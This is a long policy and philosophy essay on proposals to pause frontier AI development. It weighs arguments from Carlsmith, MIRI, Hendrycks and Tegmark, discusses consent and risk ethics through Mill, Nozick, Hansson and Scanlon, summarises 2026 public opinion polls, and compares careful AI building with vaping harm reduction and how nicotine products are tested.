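### The argument for more time

Making a more capable AI safe takes research, and if developers reach the next level of capability before that research is ready, they may build something they can't control. Carlsmith thinks critics of restraint often skip over this. Some accept that in some realistic futures humanity survives only by slowing AI down, yet they still rule out slowing it down. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those futures.

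Katja Grace wrote in her 2022 AI Impacts essay that someone who fears a machine will destroy humanity can try to build a safer machine first, or try to make sure that nobody builds the dangerous one. She headed the second approach "Averting doom by not building the doom machine" and argued that something so obvious deserved at least some consideration.

Nate Soares of MIRI argues for a pause by comparing AI to a bridge. In comments that thezvi quotes, he says that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Estimates in the lower range also come from people who aren't campaigners. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly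 severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of it. These are guesses that can't be checked against a record of past extinctions. But the bridge argument works even if they are several times too high, because nobody would open a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse either.

Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that if a private company's work might kill everyone, the law should require it to present a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power stations and airliners. He thinks going ahead should be illegal until a neutral body has certified that the work meets clear standards. Governments now require much less of AI companies.

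Waiting could also do harm, since safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or roughly 0.75%, die each year. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes an existential catastrophe. Even if superintelligence would abolish both dangers, another year's delay is worth having if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by enough. The threshold is about 0.1 percentage points if one counts the survival of civilisation, and about 1 point if one counts the lives of people now alive. A year of research that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would pass either test. Carlsmith expects delay to keep passing for at least a few years, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only people now alive, gets shorter delays from a similar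 calculation.

The same arithmetic is a problem for some pause advocates. If the risk were already below 1%, or if safety research had stalled, another year of waiting might do more harm than good. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would want a halt even then, and those who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. The result depends most on how fast research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

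Many people accept the general argument but want to pause later. More capable AIs would be more useful for safety research during the pause, and today's models may not be dangerous enough to justify the expense. People who want to stop sooner reply that governments can't halt an industry on the exact day it becomes dangerous, and that a country that has paused once will find it easier to pause again. But the lockdowns of 2020 may have made some countries less willing to repeat them. MIRI has a more practical reason for haste. Governments can hope to monitor AI chips because the supply chain is narrow, and monitoring will become much harder if the chain expands first.

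### What the time would be for

Critics of a pause often ask what it would be used for. The obvious answer is alignment research. Carlsmith points out that how long this research takes depends on who does it. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if the problem is hard and they have to solve it alone, the pause may have to be very long. AIs could do much of the work faster, but then the rules of the pause would have to let researchers keep capable models and enough chips to run them.

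Yudkowsky and Soares think the world should instead use the time to enhance human intelligence and let the enhanced people try to solve the problem, because even today's most brilliant people aren't clever enough. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the methods, then create the people, and those people would still think at the speed of biological brains. Copying a human brain into a computer would avoid that speed limit, but he believes the technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. He also notes that enhanced humans might seek power in ways nobody wants, much as a misaligned AI might.

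Hendrycks's suggestions are more modest. During his pause, companies would make their existing models more reliable, close the loopholes that let users get round safety rules, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Companies could start this work immediately. It would help with existing models, but it would not obviously help anyone learn how to control a superintelligence, so it gives little guidance on when to end an indefinite pause.

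The question "pause to do what?" has answers, but they call for different kinds of pause. A halt strict enough to stop all dangerous research could also stop the alignment research that was the reason for it. Carlsmith would therefore allow AI-assisted safety work to continue. He also prefers a standing system to a single pause, with developers stopping at each new level of capability until they meet the standard for the next one. Advocates of a simple shutdown can fairly reply that simple rules are easier to agree on and harder to cheat. Carlsmith concedes that a plain halt might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme.

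### Permanence, surveillance and the end of the pause

Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier" while promising to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever". McCoy fears a bureaucracy that keeps inventing new hurdles. The wording of the Statement on Superintelligence gives some grounds for this fear, because the scientific consensus it requires could take decades or never arrive, and a determined minority of experts might be able to withhold it.

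Carlsmith describes another way a pause could last too long. A national regulator can read a company's secrets, approve its next model and keep the secrets from its competitors. An international body would have trouble doing this. If its staff included people from China, the American government would assume that any algorithm submitted for approval would leak, and China would presumably think the same about Americans. Countries can verify a halt by counting chips and inspecting data centres, but to approve a restart they may have to examine the algorithms themselves. An international pause could therefore be harder to end than to begin, even if everyone who signed it wanted it to be temporary. Expiry dates, which Carlsmith mentions as one safeguard against abuse, would help, but the pause might then expire before the safety problem is solved.

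He is fairly sure that the world could not give up superintelligence forever even if it wanted to, because enforcement would have too many gaps. This is only partly reassuring, because a pause could still stop people who obey the law permanently while others resumed work quite soon.

How easily developers could evade a pause depends on surveillance. According to Constantin, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Hendrycks on stage in November that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This looks exaggerated for chips, because a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, with extremely specialised equipment, and large data centres need a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide.

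Ideas are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up once the power needed had fallen tenfold. At that rate, this would take a little over two years, or about four and a half for a project with a hundredth of their power. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since testing new algorithms also uses chips, although automated research could speed it up again.

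Governments would have to monitor researchers as well as machines to be confident that no such project existed anywhere, and Carlsmith finds that prospect frightening. He concludes that a large group of countries could hold a pause for a few years by controlling chips alone, but that algorithmic progress might defeat a pause meant to last for decades. Hodak's objection therefore counts much more against a long moratorium than against a short pause. MIRI wants a long moratorium, and its proposed enforcement measures include restricting the publication of algorithmic improvements and steering key researchers towards safer work.

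Enforcement could also concentrate power. No neutral institution exists to regulate AI between hostile countries in the way that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. The job might fall to one dominant state, or to a single international project that controlled the technology it was supposed to restrain. MIRI considers this risk relatively low if countries cooperate from the start, and more severe if they stop only after one of them has won a decisive lead. Carlsmith worries about it more, and also worries that democracies would give up a lead to authoritarian rivals who keep developing AI. He grants that unrestrained development might concentrate power just as badly.

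If companies keep accumulating chips and ideas during a pause on training larger models, they could make one enormous leap when it ends. People in the field call this accumulated potential an overhang. A leap would give governments and safety researchers less time to react than steady progress would. Hendrycks's version seems especially exposed to this risk, because companies that can still sell the use of their models have a strong incentive to keep buying chips. Carlsmith's step-by-step system would limit the leap, since developers would have to qualify for each level in turn, and so would the AI Futures Project's plan to keep scaling slowly until 2040. Both remedies work only while the restrictions hold, and if an agreement suddenly collapsed, whoever moved first could use the overhang.

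A pause might also discredit the people who asked for it. If governments stopped AI and nothing terrible happened, many voters would conclude that the danger had been imaginary, even though the pause might be the reason. The economic harm could be considerable. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so even people who never use AI could see their savings fall. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarisation among the ways that badly designed restraint could do harm without making anyone safer. Hendrycks thinks the American midterm elections of November 2026 showed how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians can now discuss a pause openly. But support for a pause before it starts is weak evidence that voters would still support it two years later. A pause with a stated purpose and a review date would probably be easier to defend than an indefinite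 one.

### Why two camps do not fit

The comparison with vaping treats a pause on AI as abstinence, but the proposals for a pause are a poor match. Most pause advocates have set conditions for going ahead, whereas a person who gives up nicotine for good isn't waiting for a safer product. Even Yudkowsky and Soares want someone smarter to solve the problem eventually. Hendrycks has not specified an end point, and some people would be glad if nobody ever built superintelligence, which is the closest position to lifelong abstinence. Carlsmith thinks never building it would be a serious mistake. The difference between a pause and abstinence does depend on the conditions being achievable, because a ban that ends only when every expert agrees may be much like a permanent one.

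In a 2025 post, Tegmark divided people who worry about AI into Camp A, who want to "race to superintelligence safely" because somebody will build it anyway, and Camp B, who don't want anyone to race. Both camps had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. He wrote that the Statement on Superintelligence separated them, because he invited the head of every American frontier company to sign it and none did.

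Some readers found this clarifying. One, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded with dismay that most of the money and influence in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, was in Camp A. A commenter on LessWrong said that crediting Camp A with a nuanced view was like crediting the statisticians who disputed that smoking causes cancer. That comparison is unfair to someone like Carlsmith, who thinks his own employer might help cause human extinction, because those statisticians denied the danger.

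Tegmark also observed that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. The best-known careful builders don't follow this pattern. Amodei has called for compulsory testing, and Carlsmith for certification. Carlsmith's name is also on the copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list that akrolsmir (2026) posted.

The other signatories are just as hard to classify. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several who disagree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response is better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps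 in. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll wants the world to be able to impose an indefinite ban at short notice.

Nearly all of these people went on building AI after they signed. At least one researcher has left a signatory company: Fortune reported in September 2026 that the researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A sceptic could say that the others gave up very little by signing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". So it would be wrong to count them as 1,200 converts to Camp B. But they don't fit well in Camp A either, because people who were certain that nothing could stop the race would have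 no reason to ask for a way to slow it.

Tegmark's division groups coordinated and unilateral pauses together. Carlsmith could support a suitable coordinated pause and still reject a unilateral one at present. A commenter on Tegmark's post held much the same position and complained that Tegmark and others didn't seem to understand it.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark by a self-described pessimist about alignment, treats the disagreement as one between two plans. The first is to stop the race through international agreement, and the second is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The plans are compatible in principle, but they compete for money and talent, and the writer believes far more money goes into preparing for a race than into stopping it. If so, even people with more faith in preparation might do more good by helping to stop the race.

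The same writer suspects that some careful builders mainly want status and have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. Others in the discussion disagreed, and described people who had followed the whole argument for pessimism and sincerely found parts of it unconvincing. Both kinds of people probably exist, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart. Tegmark's test at least identifies who will publicly support a prohibition now, although he mentions someone at a leading company who agreed with the Statement but was afraid to sign it.

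## Consent: who chooses the risk and who bears it

Whether AI developers race, build carefully or stop, the result will affect about eight billion people, and hardly any of them have had a say. A smoker who is thinking of switching to vapes is in a different position, because most of the danger falls on the person who decides. This difference gives an argument against the comparison:

1. An adult who vapes takes most of the risk personally.
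2. Respect for adults' choices about their own risks is one reason to offer smokers a safer product.
3. A catastrophe caused by AI would fall on people who never chose to build it or use it.
4. So respect for choice does not support building frontier AI, even carefully.

This conclusion removes only one defence of careful building, that a careful company offers people a safer way to do something they have chosen to do. Careful builders mostly rely on a different defence. Karnofsky and Carlsmith think a careful company can reduce a danger that other companies would create anyway, and people who reduce a danger to strangers don't always need the strangers' permission. Someone who drives a burning car away from a block of flats doesn't need to ask the tenants first, even though driving it is risky. But this defence covers only a company that does reduce the danger. If the company's main effect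 is to make everyone build faster, it adds to a risk that nobody agreed to, and the lack of consent becomes a serious objection.

The argument doesn't show that a pause is right either, because a pause would also affect people who had not agreed to it, including some who might have lived longer with better AI.

Defenders of the comparison can avoid the argument by dropping the second step. Many supporters of vaping want smokers to switch simply because fewer would die. Someone who compares AI with vaping on those grounds can ignore consent and ask only whether careful development lowers the expected number of deaths. This is probably the best defence of the comparison here, but it gives up one attraction of harm reduction, that the people at risk may have asked for help themselves, as drug users in Amsterdam did. Most of the people a careful AI company hopes to protect never asked it to build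 anything.

### How freely smokers choose

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of letting adults take risks with their own lives. Mill thought people should be free to do what affects only themselves, and to involve others who give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Smokers' consent often falls short of that standard. Nearly nine in ten American adults who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, according to the US Surgeon General's 2012 report on youth tobacco use. Many were addicted before they were old enough to judge the risk. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1989 that addiction undermines the claim that smokers voluntarily accept the danger.

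Vaping raises similar worries about consent. Some teenagers who have never smoked take it up, and Mill explicitly excluded children from his harm principle. Bystanders also breathe some of the aerosol. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that vaping raises the levels of nicotine and fine particles in indoor air, though people nearby probably take in less than they would from cigarettes. And because most smokers in England no longer believe that vaping is less harmful than smoking, many who keep smoking are making that choice based on false information.

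The first step of the argument is therefore only roughly true, but governments can repair much of the damage with age limits, indoor bans, honest labels and help for people who want to quit. Mill accepted warning labels on poisons because no buyer could wish not to know what was in the bottle. None of these measures would help with an AI catastrophe, because a farmer in Malawi who had read every warning and never used a chatbot would be in as much danger as someone who used one every day.

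### When may one person put another at risk?

Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk, so a rule against imposing any risk would forbid even driving. Philosophers have tried to work out which risks a person may impose on others without their consent. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to the same act, such as training an AI that has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

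Mill thought that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, and he counted "a definite risk of damage" as well as damage itself. In one of his examples, a man is about to step on to an unsafe bridge. An official may pull him back if he doesn't know about the danger, but should only warn him if he does know and the bridge might hold, because the risk is his to take. A liberal would treat an adult smoker in roughly the same way. The AI developer is more like a coach driver who wants to cross with everybody on board, and Mill would let the official stop the coach.

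Mill says society may interfere only with conduct that could damage others, but that possible damage doesn't always justify interference. For example, a candidate who wins a competitive examination hurts the losers, and society rightly allows this. So Mill's principle allows laws on frontier AI but doesn't settle what they should be.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks how high the risk of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it is itself a violation. One answer he considers is that the permissible risk shrinks as the harm gets worse, which would allow very little risk of death. Another is to allow risky acts as long as the person responsible pays for any harm. Nozick saw that this fails for death, because nobody can compensate the victim, and that people would live in fear if others could injure them and pay afterwards. If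 an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

A company could try to pay people in advance for the risk itself. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety measures. At that rate, a 1% risk of death is worth $130,000 per person. Paying this to 340 million Americans would cost about $44 trillion, which is more than the country produces in a year, and people in other countries would have to be paid too. The official figure is meant for much smaller risks, so many people would probably demand more.

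Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If the law bars someone with epilepsy from driving, that person loses something almost everyone relies on, so the people made safer should help pay for taxis. He did not extend this to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on other people, or to a manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process. If governments forbid a company to train a superintelligence, the company looks more like the manufacturer than the driver, and on this view they would probably owe it nothing.

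The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that a person has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only if her exposure is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Traffic can meet this condition, because drivers endanger each other but all get to travel. Hansson wants the system to benefit each person it exposes, so large gains for other people don't make up for a loss to her.

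Frontier AI doesn't currently meet this condition. The farmer in Malawi and a shareholder in San Francisco would run the same risk of extinction, but nothing guarantees the farmer a share of the gains, and the farmer doesn't expose the shareholder to a comparable danger in return. A project might satisfy Hansson if it shared its benefits widely and waited until the risk was low enough for everyone to benefit on balance, but that would require much more than a careful company.

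### Before the gamble or after it

Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), think an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. They compare individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up. When an act is risky, they disagree about which objections to compare. Some look at each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view), and others at how the worst-off person fares afterwards (the *ex post* view).

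Johann Frick, who defends the first view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise full health. Beforehand, the second vaccine looks like the better choice for every child. But about 1,000 children would die, and a dead child has a much stronger complaint than a child with a limp, so people who judge afterwards prefer the vaccine that causes the limp.

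When a million children each run a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death, some are almost certain to die. That is one reason to count the dead child's complaint in full, even though the risk to any particular child was tiny. The reason doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe, because everyone shares a single risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, there is a 99% chance that it has no victims. The two views, counting complaints in full and discounting them by their probability, are therefore closer here than over the vaccines. A contractualist could still refuse to discount unlikely deaths, but would then have to object to air travel, since aircraft occasionally crash and kill people on the ground who didn't choose to fly.

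Judging afterwards could even favour building. If advanced AI would cure a disease, some people will almost certainly die of that disease during a delay, whereas there might never be any victims of a catastrophe. The *ex ante* view gives different results for different people. Someone of 80 with an incurable illness might reasonably accept a 1% risk for a good chance of a cure. A healthy child of ten has much less reason to hurry, because most of the benefits would still be there in ten years, perhaps at a lower risk. On this view, the child's objection may be the hardest for developers to answer, provided waiting would make the technology safer.

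### Carlsmith's objection to private companies

Carlsmith objects both to private companies gambling with everyone's safety and to their having the power to do so. His objection would therefore also apply to a company that had this power but had so far chosen not to use it, and he wants no company ever to get it. In a footnote he extends this ideal to governments and multilateral projects, though he is less sure that it is feasible if anyone ever builds superintelligence. His doubt is understandable, since somebody would have to make the final decision.

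Working at such a company while holding this view is awkward. Carlsmith recognises that an act with good consequences may still be forbidden, for instance because it violates somebody's rights. He doesn't try to settle the matter in detail, but he has a fairly strong intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are acting rightly. That may well be correct for a researcher who only makes a model safer, but it is harder to extend to the company's decision to train the model.

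### What Americans tell pollsters

Even if nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, their opinions might still count for something. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Some of these people may have had no firm view, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same result, 63%, from a February survey that let people say they weren't sure, as 16% did.

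Questions about extinction are more sensitive to wording. In September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems fair, but "could potentially" sets a low bar, and someone who put the chance at 1% could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned". Another pollster asked 3,008 registered voters in early summer whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, and 27% thought it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The Quinnipiac respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than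 about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Quinnipiac gave four options for what AI companies should do, including stopping and slowing down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, asked about an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. Common Dreams reports on a Data for Progress poll about a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules.

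| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety; 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar plan | More than two-thirds agree |

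Many people who want AI to slow down will probably agree to a pause if the pollster describes only a pause, but more of them prefer a slowdown when given the choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same September, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for outside checks is firmer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The same poll found that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

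### Can anyone consent for everyone?

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would end only with strong public buy-in, among other conditions. This would give the people at risk a kind of collective veto, which is much more than they have now. But it isn't consent in the ordinary sense, because a majority can't agree to a risk on behalf of the people it outvotes.

Hansson argued in 2006 that medicine's idea of informed consent doesn't transfer to decisions that affect many people at once. A patient can refuse an operation without affecting anyone else's treatment, but if everyone affected by a new bridge had the same right, one person could block it. Among eight billion people, some will always refuse to let anyone build a superintelligence and others will refuse to wait for one. People can reasonably ask only for a fair way of deciding, in which those at risk take part.

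Opinion polls are a poor way of deciding. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and most of the polls above covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. More people feel positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A pause advocate who wants to follow the majority therefore has to say which majority. Careful builders can't claim these people's permission either, because someone who likes having a translator on their phone hasn't agreed to a 1% chance of extinction.

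Elections carry more authority, since voters can remove a government that gets it wrong. But voters choose between candidates on many issues at once. In Jain's account, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither main party to handle AI well. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed on little about who should regulate AI. A law written about frontier AI, after candidates had argued about it in a campaign, would be better evidence of consent than a general election victory, though people abroad would still have no vote.

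Adults in the Future of Life Institute survey ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest when asked who should decide whether to develop very advanced AI. AI companies came fourth. That fits the Quinnipiac finding that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and it suggests that most people don't accept a developer's promise to be careful as a substitute for asking for their consent.

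A treaty could protect people across borders, as one did with nuclear testing. Tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout over people who had no say in them. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop such tests. Their treaty protected people who hadn't been consulted, but it didn't bind France and China, which refused to sign and went on to test in the open air. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The court never decided whether France was entitled to expose them to fallout, because France announced that it would move its tests underground.

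Another weakness of an AI treaty is that many of the governments signing it would be ones their citizens can't remove, so their signatures would be doubtful evidence of what those citizens want. A treaty with wide support would still come closer to consent than a decision by one company's board or one country's voters.

### The people who would lose by waiting

The best reply to the whole argument is that delay also harms people who never consented to it. Someone with cancer might die waiting for a treatment that AI would have discovered. Many Americans expect large benefits from the technology, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A government that orders a pause makes the choice for those patients, just as a developer makes it for everyone else, so no available option has everyone's consent.

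Pause advocates can answer that failing to supply a benefit is different from causing a harm. People sue a factory whose chemicals made them sick, but nobody sues a scientist who retired a year before she would have found a cure. A pause leaves patients with an illness they already had, whereas a reckless developer exposes healthy people to a new danger.

Opponents of a pause reply that a government imposing one would be doing more than declining to help. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating, the patient's family will blame the gunman as well as the disease. Opponents think a ban that stops companies from developing medicines is more like the gunman's act than like a scientist retiring. The philosopher Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as separate from both killing and letting die, and the surgeon example shows why someone might draw that distinction.

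But the difference seems to depend on whether the patient has a claim to the help, rather than on force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also wrongs the patient, even if nobody forced the surgeon to leave, because the patient has a claim to that surgeon's help. If someone forces a scientist to retire, the scientist has a complaint, but it would be odd for every future patient to claim damages too, since people don't generally have a claim to discoveries that nobody has made yet. Opponents can fairly answer that the patients die either way, and that a decent government should care about this whether or not anyone could sue.

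The surgeon example also leaves out the danger to other people. Suppose the operation had a 1% chance of blowing up the hospital. Stopping it would still be terrible for the patient, but few would compare the person who stopped it with a gunman. One opponent of pauses who uses the surgeon example concedes that the case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low. If so, the dispute is mostly about the size of the risk, and the distinction between harming and not helping matters less than either side hopes.

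American law lets regulators delay treatments that might save lives. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that dying patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that have passed only early safety trials. The danger was mainly to the patients, who were willing to accept it. They would presumably have no stronger claim to a technology that also endangered everyone else.

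Consent therefore counts on both sides, though it probably counts for more against imposing a new risk of death than against postponing a possible cure. In Carlsmith's view, even people who care only about themselves would probably gain from a few years' delay. Not everyone would, and someone with six months to live may have good reason to disagree. A government that orders a pause should take such people seriously, for example by exempting narrow medical AI, as both MIRI and Hendrycks propose, and by spending more on other medical research.

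### Harm to a chatbot's own users

The comparison with vaping works much better for the products AI companies already sell. About one in four American adults use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Many of the risks fall on the user, who can stop, switch to another product or never start.

Chatbots raise doubts about consent that critics have long raised about cigarettes. Families have been suing OpenAI since 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn users of the dangers. Other families blame the chatbot for delusions, further suicides and a murder-suicide. OpenAI has added protections for teenagers, including parental controls. If the allegations are true, some users were too young to consent and others weren't properly warned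 of the risk. Violence also harms people other than the user, as smoke does, though far more directly.

Tobacco regulators' tools make sense for these harms. Governments can set age limits and punish false claims about safety, and companies can design chatbots that respond better to suicidal users. Someone who switches to a better chatbot is safer even if nobody else switches, just as a smoker who switches to vapes is. The vaping dispute over new users also applies to chatbots, since one that parents trust may protect teenagers who would have used a worse one and attract teenagers who would have used none.

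## Whether the safer alternative exists and can be tested

Harm reduction needs a safer alternative and some way to show that it is safer. Researchers have measured what vapes and cigarettes emit and what ends up in users' bodies, and they have run trials to see whether smokers switch. A smoker who is thinking of switching can look up the results, but someone who prefers a careful AI company to a reckless one has much less evidence to consult. For the comparison with vaping to hold, careful AI development would have to pass something like the tests that nicotine products have been through.

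### How researchers test a nicotine product

The simplest test is to have a machine puff on the product and measure the chemicals that come out. *Exposure to Toxic Compounds Using Alternative Smoking Products* (2025) brings together independent studies of the substances that the FDA and the World Health Organization most want to reduce. Compared with cigarette smoke, levels of these substances were about 98% lower in e-cigarette vapour and about 91% lower in the aerosol from heated tobacco, which warms the leaf without burning it.

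Machine tests can understate how much smoke people inhale, because people don't smoke the way machines do. "Light" cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke, so the machines recorded less tar. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, took bigger puffs and got roughly as much smoke as before. Researchers therefore also look for toxicants in users' bodies. *Comparison of Nicotine and Toxicant Exposure in Users of Electronic Cigarettes*, a study of 5,105 people, found lower levels of tobacco carcinogens and other toxicants in people who only vaped than in people who only smoked, though higher levels than in people who had never used tobacco.

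Those groups may have differed in other ways, such as age or how heavily they had once smoked. Kim Pulvers and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 by randomly assigning 186 smokers either to receive vapes or to carry on as usual. After six weeks, a marker of one potent carcinogen had fallen much more in the group given vapes.

A less toxic product helps only if smokers switch to it. Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj (2019), in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, gave 886 people at English stop-smoking clinics either a vape starter kit or their choice of patches, gum and similar products. Everyone also had weekly counselling for at least four weeks. A year later, 18.0% of the vape group had stopped smoking, against 9.9% of the others, as confirmed by breath tests for carbon monoxide. Of those who quit in the vape group, 80% were still vaping. Supporters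 of harm reduction consider that a success, while some sceptics see it as the same addiction in another form.

One trial can mislead, so Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, regularly summarizes the research on vaping and quitting smoking. Its *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies of 29,861 adults. Eleven of the studies, with 4,114 people, compared vapes with nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum. Out of every 100 people who try to quit with vapes, 8 to 10 might stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 out of 100 who use nicotine replacement. The reviewers are confident that the difference is real.

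The alternative with the longest record is snus, a moist tobacco that users tuck under the upper lip. Swedish men have used it in large numbers for decades, and Swedish records let researchers link a man's tobacco use to his cause of death. In 2007 *The Lancet* published a study of about 280,000 construction workers. Snus users who had never smoked had no more lung or mouth cancer than men who used no tobacco, but they had twice the risk of pancreatic cancer. Ten years later, Araghi and colleagues pooled nine studies with 424,152 men and found no link with pancreatic cancer. Byhamre and colleagues have since found that men who used snus but had never smoked died at a 28% higher rate than men who used no tobacco, although habits such as drinking could explain some of the difference. Scientists still disagree about how harmful snus is, but hardly any think it is nearly as harmful as smoking.

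Vapes have no such record, because they became popular only around 2010. The evidence on snus can't show what inhaling vapor does, because nobody inhales snus. One study that Scienceline describes found more chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, an incurable lung condition, among vapers than among people who neither vaped nor smoked. Such findings are hard to interpret because 84% of American adults who vape either smoke or used to.

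Evidence about shorter-term harm has improved quickly. The previous edition of the Cochrane review, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), included so few serious illnesses that vapes could have caused anywhere from about a quarter fewer than nicotine replacement to twice as many. Nine months later, with several more studies, the reviewers judged that there was probably no difference, though they still want longer and larger trials.

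### What the tests depend on

These methods work best on a product that stays the same long enough to study. Vapes meet this condition only roughly. Halfway through Hajek and colleagues' trial, the manufacturer discontinued the starter kit, so 42 people received a different one, and participants bought their own liquids after the first bottle. But every version heated a liquid without burning tobacco, so smokers can still learn something about next year's vapes from the results.

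The methods also work only if there is a comparison group and harm appears in some users before everyone has taken the risk. In 2019 American hospitals began to see vapers with severe lung injuries. By February 2020 there had been 2,807 hospital admissions, including 68 deaths. Investigators linked the outbreak mainly to vitamin E acetate, a thickener in illegally sold marijuana vapes. Most people who vaped nicotine were unharmed, so investigators could look for what the sick people had used that the others hadn't.

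AI models are harder to study in all three respects, though not equally. A given version of a model is fixed, because its weights stay the same until the developer retrains it, but developers release new versions every few months. Hajek's trial ran from May 2015 to February 2018. If a trial of a frontier model took that long, its results would describe a model that most customers had stopped using years earlier.

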